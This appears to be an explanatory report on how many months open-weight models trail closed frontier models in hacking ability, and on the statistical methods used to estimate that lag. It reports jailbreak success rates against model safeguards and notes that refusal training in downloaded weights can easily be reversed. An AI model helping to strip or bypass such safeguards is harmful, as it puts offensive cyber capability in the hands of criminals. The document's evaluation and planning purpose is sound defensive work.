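# The lag between closed frontier and open-weight AI models in hacking capability, and its use in planning

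## Closed models, downloadable models and why the time between them matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code, and the most capable can also find flaws in existing code and use them to break into computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested these skills since 2023. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest models have consistently been ones that a company keeps on its own servers, while models that anyone can download have trailed. The length of the delay matters to people who defend computer networks because a company can refuse or ban customers of its own service but has no control over someone who runs a copy of a model on a private machine.

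Closed and open-weight models differ in who holds their weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve a model's performance, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic does with its Claude models. Users send requests through a website, or from their own software, to the developer's servers and receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone can download, run and modify. GLM from Z.ai, V4-Pro from DeepSeek and Kimi from Moonshot AI, all Chinese companies, are among the strongest recent open-weight models.

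Some writers call open-weight models "open-source", but most don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training data and code (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). The distinction hardly matters for hacking, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

### What a developer loses when it publishes the weights

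A company that runs a closed model can limit customers' access to the model's full ability by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns and closing them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cyber "jailbreaks" (requests written to slip past a refusal), so about one in twelve still gets through. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it judges to be higher-risk.

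According to AISI, a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, control who has access and withdraw the model. The developer cannot monitor a model running on private systems, or ban a user who has no account. A fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker who profits from the weakness will keep the old copy. Withdrawing the model does not remove copies that have already spread. However, AISI points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a developer can still slow the spread by halting downloads, and can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

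Refusal training survives publication because it shapes the weights themselves, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI considers filters shipped with the model trivial to disable, though they still guard against accidents and the least sophisticated users. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable. In joint work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found this more than ten times as effective at resisting later tampering as defences added after training. It is unclear how well this would carry over to hacking, because a model that writes good code probably has to learn a lot about how code fails.

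Open-weight models also have benefits. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and keep using the same version even if the provider retires it. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

### How evaluators test hacking ability

An exploit is working code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. It is "end-to-end" if it achieves the attacker's goal rather than only crashing a program. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe a Firefox user who opens a web page and leaves without clicking anything, after which an attacker can read the files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 achieved this in their experiments with about $1,000 worth of computing.

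The simplest tests are narrow cyber tasks, which are short exercises in one hacking skill with an answer that evaluators can check. AISI compares open-weight and closed models on 70 of these tasks, in areas such as web security and cryptography. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task.

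A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a whole multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A range therefore also tests whether a model can plan and keep going, which a short task cannot show. It is still easier than most real targets because nobody defends the network, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and AISI has planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI removed the planted route from a harder range and strengthened its security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two closed models in its title solved this harder range in every completed run.

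### What an uplift finding claims

None of these tests involves a human attacker. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the other tools available, and evaluators have to recruit people to measure it directly. A biology study in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is an example. One group of non-experts used frontier models (the most capable of their time) to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, while a comparison group had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the models, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean slightly more than half of the group with the models did.

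If AISI had recruited virologists, the internet group would presumably have done well unaided and the models would have added less. Uplift therefore depends on who is using the model, and a claim that a model helps attackers should specify which ones. For hacking, De Gregorio distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Less-skilled individuals can carry out attacks otherwise beyond them, criminal groups gain scale and speed, and state-sponsored attackers, who already have considerable skill, mainly increase the output of their human operators. A criminal-tier finding is about low-resource criminals, meaning those with little money, skill or staff. They also depend most on what the public can obtain, since a state service can build or steal what it cannot download.

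Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models that solved Zero Energy could help a human attacker. Range scores could understate uplift, because a model that stalls when it works alone may succeed with a person steering it. They could also overstate it, because a model that succeeds in a laboratory may be of little use to someone who cannot set it up.

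Test results also overstate what a criminal with an ordinary account gets from a closed model, because evaluators who want to measure its full capability switch off its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results for the closed American models with safeguards off and states that the public versions keep them on. AISI also tested the two Astra models on Zero Energy with safeguards off. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says that the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate verification for its cyber functions.

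It is uncertain how much less hacking capability the public can get from a closed model than evaluators can. In its trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, AISI said it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, though, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can get more or less whatever the evaluators got. Other barriers remain. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's reminder that a real attacker would also have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace any security team on watch.

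### A finding in spring, a download in autumn

Suppose evaluators report in spring that a closed model would help low-skill criminals if its safeguards were off. The public version blocks that help. In autumn, another company publishes the weights of a model that does equally well on the same tests. From then on, the spring finding probably applies to people whom no provider can monitor or cut off.

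If the safeguards held, spring is too early, because the criminals could only reach the blocked version. Choosing autumn, the natural answer, assumes that two models with equal test scores give equal help to a novice. A criminal group also needs time to turn a download into a working operation. To keep these matters separate, the table lists five dates, with months invented for illustration.

| Date | Invented case | Who can use the capability |
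|---|---|---|
| First shown inside a laboratory | February | The developer's staff and any testers they invite |
| Public release of the closed model | April | Customers, as far as the safeguards allow |
| Test result published | May | The same customers, but defenders now know |
| Open-weight match | October | Anyone who can run the downloaded model |
| First criminal use | December | Criminals, in real operations |

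Writers who refer to "the gap" may mean any of several intervals. The waiting time, from the first showing of the capability in February to the first open-weight match in October, is eight months here. The release-date lag, between the two public releases, is six months. Criminals then need two months of conversion time. A defender who first hears of the capability in May has a preparation window of five months, three fewer than the waiting time, because nobody outside the laboratory knew in February.

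Real cases do not always contain all five dates in this order. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. Moonshot could still have closed accounts until the weights were published, so the open-weight date is the date the weights became available to download, not the launch date. First criminal use is the hardest date to establish. De Gregorio observes that investigators struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, and the first known case may come well after the first actual one.

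Events in 2026 came close to the invented case. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated end-to-end exploits on its own. Only trusted defenders were given access, so there was no public release from which to measure the lag. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building such exploits, and that attackers in simulated tests could get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside measurements would also be useful.

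### Who measures the lag

Four organisations supply most of those measurements. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025 and compares models on its own private tasks and ranges. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, combines results from many tests into a single scale, on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. On all-round ability, it placed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks how far such models lag and how fast the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI also keeps a separate index for hacking. Lyptus Research measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its study, which The Decoder reported on, used 291 tasks.

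AISI, Lyptus and Epoch AI use quite different methods, but their recent estimates of the lag in hacking ability all fall between four and seven months. AISI estimates 4 to 7 months, Lyptus about 5.7, and Epoch AI's Barry 6 to 7, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

AISI describes this interval as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Some commentators doubt that there is much left to prepare for. An article in Lawfare argues that it is too late to contain these abilities, because open-weight models are already extremely useful for a range of offensive tasks. The argument is sound for those tasks, and restricting closed models will not take the ability back, but it is weaker for skills that have so far appeared only in closed models. According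 to a December 2026 report in Enter.co, *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind and thinks they could gain abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

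## How a lag in months is calculated

Hacking tests produce scores, so stating the lag in months requires converting a difference in scores into time. The simplest way is to match an open-weight model with an older closed model with a similar score and compare their release dates. Evaluators can also divide the score gap by how fast closed models have been improving, or compare the length of task each model can complete. These methods can give answers several months apart for the same models.

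### Matching with an older closed model

The matching method in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag as gap = D − T, where D is the release date of the open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap does not measure how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

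Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the lag depends on the rule for matching them. In an invented example, an open-weight model scores 52 in June, and closed models scored 50 in January and 55 in March. Under yaroslavvb's rule, the lag is three months, because closed models first scored 52 or higher in March. Choosing the closed model with the nearest score, or the latest one that the open model has beaten, gives January and a lag of five months.

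Scores also contain measurement error. For each day in its analysis, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It tests significance by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating every model's score on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the open-weight model scores higher than a closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up. By this method, the gap averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's central estimate must be higher than the closed model's.

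The 5% rule favours the open-weight model when its score is uncertain, and scores are less certain when there are fewer tests. A model could therefore appear to have caught up with recent closed models only because nobody had tested it enough. This is a particular risk for hacking, where there are often few tests. UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and its confidence interval was wider than those of the other models.

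AISI does not give a numerical threshold for when two models count as equally capable. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which is why it estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months.

### Dividing the score gap by the speed of progress

Trend reading uses the whole history of closed models instead of a single match. The lag in years is the score gap divided by the number of points the closed frontier gains per year. This requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of progress, and the percentage of tasks solved isn't such a scale. Going from 89% to 99% is usually harder than going from 50% to 60%, because the last tasks are the most difficult.

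CAISI gets a more even scale from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It works out from a set of exam results how able each student is and how difficult each question is. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the models are the students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

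p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has an even chance of solving it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given rise in θ multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point rise multiplies the odds by ten. It raises a 50% chance of success (odds of 1 to 1) to about 91% (10 to 1). On harder tasks, it raises a 10% chance to about 53%, or a 1% chance to about 9%.

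CAISI estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results together. The models don't all have to complete the same tests, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks. It fits a straight trend line through the models that set new records, starting with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. If that line rose by a hypothetical 500 points a year, an open-weight model 200 points below it would be 0.4 years behind, or about five months.

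Epoch AI's figures can be used to calculate a lag in months, though for general ability rather than hacking. The analysis that found an average lag of four months also found an average gap of 8 index points, and Epoch AI puts the frontier's progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points takes nearly seven months, and the gap's 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to about six to nine and a half months. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Depending on the method, the same 8-point gap therefore corresponds to a lag of between four and eight and a half months.

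Some of this spread comes from changes in the rate of improvement, which a straight line averages out. If closed models have recently started improving faster, dividing the capability gap by their slower long-run average rate makes the lag look longer than it is.

Another drawback of using one ability score per model is that it doesn't show which tasks the model solved. In the simple version of the theory that CAISI uses, two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number get the same score, whichever tasks they solve. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed model's score by doing well on easier tasks while failing the few that matter most to an attacker.

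The measured lag also depends on the mix of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a hacking index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. Barry estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months by placing GLM-5.3 on this index and looking back to when the closed frontier had the same score. If open-weight models were closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, an index weighted towards exploits would mostly fail to show the difference.

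### Comparing the length of task each model can complete

A time horizon is easier to interpret than index points because its unit is human working time. In an early calculation for hacking, Peters (2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*) measured a task's difficulty by the time a person needs for it, fitted curves to the results of five benchmarks, and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best models in June 2025, this was six minutes, and it had been doubling roughly every five months.

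If the closed frontier's horizon doubles at a steady rate, the lag follows from the ratio between the two horizons:

lag = doubling time × log2(closed horizon / open horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the two models. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. If the best closed model can complete four-hour tasks and the best open-weight model two-hour tasks, the ratio is 2, the logarithm is 1 and the lag is 5.7 months. If the open-weight model can complete only one-hour tasks, the ratio is 4, the logarithm is 2 and the lag is 11.4 months. Lyptus's estimate of the lag is also 5.7 months, so the open-weight models it tested presumably had about half the horizon of the closed ones.

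The doubling time is itself an estimate, and it can change a good deal. In November 2025, AISI estimated it at 8 months for its narrow cyber tasks. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI calculates the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

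The table applies the formula to both of AISI's doubling times and to Lyptus's.

| Doubling time | Lag if the closed horizon is twice the open one | Ratio of closed to open horizon if the lag is six months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 1.7 |
| 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 2.1 |
| 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 2.4 |

A six-month lag means a wider gap in ability when closed models improve faster. If the length of the tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 8 months, they can complete tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes when an open-weight model can complete one-hour tasks. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they can complete tasks of nearly two and a half hours.

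The lag can also shrink in months while the gap in ability stays the same. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the 2026 models. If the doubling time was 8 months in the earlier period, a lag of 8 months, the middle of the range, means that closed models could complete tasks twice as long as open-weight models could. If the doubling time was 4.7 months in the later period, a lag of 5.5 months, again the middle of the range, means tasks about 2.25 times as long. On these figures, open-weight models did not narrow the gap in task length. However, AISI's estimate of 4.7 months describes progress since late 2024, so it may suit the earlier period as well. In that case, the ratio would have fallen from about 3.25 to 2.25, and open-weight models would have narrowed the gap. Telling which is right requires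 a better estimate of how fast closed models were improving in 2025.

The formula stops working when models can solve a test's hardest tasks. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even within the token limit, so its true horizon could be far longer than the suite can measure. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the 4.7-month trend by a wide margin, and AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend. A lag calculated from their horizons would be a rough lower bound.

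### How old the best match is

A published lag applies to a particular day. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of models. CAISI dates the release of GLM-5.2's weights to 16 June, when Opus 4.6 was 131 days old. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 22 June, when Opus 4.6 would have been 137 days old.

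From then on, the closed model's age increases by one day every day. By 26 July it was 171 days, assuming nobody had released a better open-weight model. This figure depends only on Opus 4.6's release date, so the disagreement about GLM-5.2's release date doesn't affect it.

The age drops when a better open-weight model comes out. UK AISI and CAISI had found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. If Kimi K3 had matched a closed model from 1 April, the age would have fallen from 171 days to 117 overnight. The age rises again between releases, so a plot of it over time has a sawtooth shape. A lag reported on the day of an open release is at its lowest, while a daily average, such as Epoch AI's, includes the rise between releases. In the GLM-5.2 example, the average from 16 June to 26 July is 151 days, 20 more than on release day.

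The calculation uses only the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind on a general measure of ability. Someone looking for the most capable model to download would choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag that day was 93 days.

A new closed model does not change the age of the closed models that open-weight developers have already matched. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the closed frontier moved further ahead but this age stayed the same, so a defender who tracked only the age would have missed the advance.

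### How long a new capability takes to spread

The age is the time from a closed model's release to today, while the waiting time starts when a capability is first shown and ends when an open-weight model matches it. The wait for Opus 4.6's skills on narrow tasks was about 131 days, counting from its public release to the release of GLM-5.2. The wait for the skills that Mythos Preview showed in April was still going on in July.

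A closed model's age on the day an open-weight model matches it is a good forecast of the next lag only if the lag stays constant, which it doesn't when closed models suddenly jump ahead. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether future open-weight models will replicate the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An age of 171 days in July was therefore weak evidence about when a Mythos-like model would become available to download. The release could have come a few weeks later or more than a year later.

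Averaging only the waits that have already ended makes the estimate too short, because it leaves out the capabilities that no open-weight model has matched. A capability that first appeared three months ago can contribute a wait of at most three months, so recent capabilities enter the average only if open-weight models matched them quickly. Older capabilities that remain unmatched are left out even though their waits are already long.

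If no open-weight model has matched a closed model's capability yet, the full lag is unknown. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for using such incomplete records. Medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, since they know only that each patient survived at least until then. Applied to AI models, it treats a capability that has gone unmatched for eight months as evidence that the lag is longer than eight months.

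In an invented example, open-weight models matched three of six capabilities after 3, 4 and 6 months. The other three are still unmatched 5, 8 and 9 months after they first appeared. The median of the three completed lags is 4 months. The table shows the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses all six capabilities.

| Months since first shown | What happens | Capabilities under observation | Estimated share still unmatched |
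|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One is matched | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 4 | One is matched | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 5 | The record of one ends, unmatched | 4 | 67% |
| 6 | One is matched | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 8 and 9 | The records of the last two end, unmatched | 2, then 1 | 44% |

Each time a capability is matched, the calculation counts only the capabilities still under observation. At six months, one of the remaining three is matched, so the share still unmatched falls by a third. That brings it below half, which makes the median wait six months rather than four. The data end at nine months, so they can't show how long the slowest capabilities will take.

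The method assumes that capabilities open-weight models have not yet matched are otherwise like the rest, which may not be true of a new kind of skill, such as building sophisticated exploits from start to finish. The corrected estimate will be too short if the new skill is harder to reproduce than earlier ones, and too long if open-weight developers have become faster. The capabilities are also not independent, since a single open release can match several on the same day. Six capabilities might therefore provide little more information than two or three independent ones.

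### Choices that change the answer

For an open-weight model, the choice between the announcement date and the date the weights are released often changes the lag by only a week or two. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Using the announcement date would make the lag two weeks too short.

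The date chosen for the closed model can make a larger difference. A developer may use a model internally for months before the public can, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Outsiders seldom know when internal use began, so public release is the practical starting point. A single model can also have several dates. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. The lag for that capability starts with the newer version, even though both versions have the same name.

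The calculated lag depends on whether average scores or first successes are compared. In The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, well behind the most capable American models, which averaged 28.5. But UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done so in earlier tests. If the first success is what counts, open-weight models had already reached this capability.

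A first success is a reasonable measure when an attacker can easily try many times. With a one-in-ten chance each time, ten attempts produce at least one success about 65% of the time. The average is more relevant when a failed attempt would alert the victim. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%.

Time horizons also depend on the required success rate. Lyptus reports horizons at 50% success and AISI at 80%. If an open-weight model matches a closed one at 50% but is less consistent, its horizon at 80% will be shorter, so a lag will appear at 80% but not at 50%.

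Models usually do better with a larger token budget, which lets them work for longer. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, that improvement equals ten months of progress, more than the lag Lyptus found between open-weight and closed models. If only the closed model got the larger budget, the measured lag would mostly reflect the difference in budgets.

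Equal budgets remove most but not all of this problem. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so a low limit could hide part of the closed frontier's lead. Reassuringly, AISI's matches on narrow tasks stayed the same when it raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. However, attackers are more likely to have a fixed amount of money than a fixed number of tokens. A range attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so equal spending would buy nearly twice as many tokens for the open-weight model. The three methods account for this only if the evaluator sets the budget in dollars.

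Evaluators can also draw out less of one model's ability than another's. AISI says that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. An attacker who specialises in one model may find similar improvements for hacking that a laboratory testing thirty models misses.

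Public benchmarks make the lag look shorter, since developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The benchmarks cover various abilities, so the difference may not be the same for hacking, but it is a good reason to give more weight to tests whose tasks have never been public.

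**Safeguards.** Most tests count a refusal as a failure, so safeguards lower a closed model's score and make the lag look shorter. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards but left refusal training in place in every model, including the open-weight ones. Refusal training probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's score for building exploits, because the model refused none of the ten tasks on which CAISI counted refusals.

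Testing models with their safeguards switched off is the right way to date when a capability first existed. Judging which model a criminal would choose today requires comparing closed models as the public gets them with open-weight models without restrictions. If the closed models' safeguards hold, an open-weight model can already be more useful to a criminal even while trailing by six months in every capability test.

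## Measured lags on cyber tasks and simulated networks

In July 2026, AISI published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack. On the short tasks, the models were four and five months behind the closed frontier. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind and V4-Pro was further behind. Most other measurements from 2026 are close to these figures, except for how reliably a model finishes a whole attack, where the best closed models still had a clear lead in the summer of 2026.

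### Short tasks

On the 70 narrow tasks from AISI, GLM-5.2 matched both OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. Both closed models date from February 2026, which gives the four-month lag. The match held at all four levels of difficulty, so GLM-5.2 was not making up for failures on hard tasks with extra successes on easy ones. But only eight tasks are at the hardest level, so a small difference there would be easy to miss.

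V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, and was far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, the costs per task were $15.17 and $6.12, respectively. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

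Lags of four and five months are shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025. They are based on only two models, but the models come from different companies, so one unusually good release is less likely to explain the change.

The gap in ability may have shrunk less than the lag in months. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the exercises in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and GPT-5 solved 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CTF-Archive, a benchmark based on 285 difficult hacking exercises, and GPT-5.5 solved about 70%. GPT-5's odds of success were therefore about 4.3 times DeepSeek V3.1's, and GPT-5.5's were about 3.7 times GLM-5.2's. The comparison is rough because the exercises differ between the two years, but it does not suggest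 that open-weight models had come much closer to the best closed models of the day.

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 using an overall hacking score, which combines CTF-Archive, a test of exploit building and two older benchmarks. The agreement between CAISI's and AISI's results is useful because AISI's tasks are private, while CTF-Archive and the exploit test are public. If Z.ai had tuned GLM-5.2 for public hacking benchmarks, CAISI would probably have found a shorter lag than AISI did.

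The non-profit SaferAI similarly judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, but Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, which makes the comparison with that model much less certain.

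*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of Lyptus Research's results, identifies the open-weight model with the 5.7-month lag as GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2. The best closed models in the study had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about three hours. GLM-5 was one doubling behind, so it presumably had the same chance on tasks that take an expert about an hour and a half. The Decoder reports that ten security professionals took part in the study.

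With so few professionals, the human times may be inaccurate, but this affects the lag less than it affects the horizons. If the professionals took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every model's horizon would double, but the ratio between GLM-5's horizon and those of the closed models would stay the same, and so would the lag. The lag would change only if the timing errors were proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others.

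Estimates also go out of date quickly. On 4 June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). At the time, the better match in AISI's published results was between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, which was a little over six months old. GLM-5.2 came out twelve days later, so Strait's estimate is consistent with the four months that AISI later reported for GLM-5.2.

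### A long attack on a simulated network

The lag was longer when models had to carry out a whole attack. AISI gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 stopped on average at step 11 of 32, about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Until then, it had kept pace with Opus 4.6, and it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind for the first third of the attack, as it was on the short tasks, and its overall lag was longer because it stalled there.

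V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability. V4-Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, above AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months is within the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025. The evidence that open-weight models are catching up comes mainly from the short tasks.

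AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks for two reasons. It has far fewer ranges than tasks, although results on its other ranges were broadly similar. It also cannot tell from a model's progress why the model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for one step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan. Because the steps come in sequence, lacking one skill can stop a model from reaching later steps it could have completed.

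Some evidence suggests that long plans used to be the obstacle for open models. CyberScoop quotes Ziegler, of the security firm XBOW, as saying that half a year earlier an open-source model on a long, complex task "would just get lost". He says cheaper models can now overtake frontier ones when given more time.

More time does help on AISI's ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two of them, The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no point at which this stopped.

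The low price of open-weight models could therefore make up for some of their lag. An attempt at The Last Ones cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6 would pay for about 71 attempts with V4-Pro. But the extra attempts help little if V4-Pro gets stuck at the same step every time.

### One completion in ten attempts

In the joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, averaging 17 steps and completing one of its ten attempts. How far Kimi K3 lags behind closed frontier models depends on what counts as catching up.

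If a single completion is enough to count as catching up, Kimi K3 was three to four months behind closed models. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Assuming that this attack was The Last Ones, closed models completed it in April. The lag is measured to the planned release of Kimi K3's weights in late July, and TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released them.

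The lag can be estimated less precisely from average progress. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had matched Opus 4.5, so the first closed model to average 17 steps was probably newer than Opus 4.5. That would make the lag less than about eight months.

Kimi K3 had not caught up if catching up means completing the attack as reliably as the best closed models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. If two models were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as one against six would happen about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as one against seven about 2%.

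A model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of completing the attack at least once, while a model that succeeds six or seven times in ten needs two or three.

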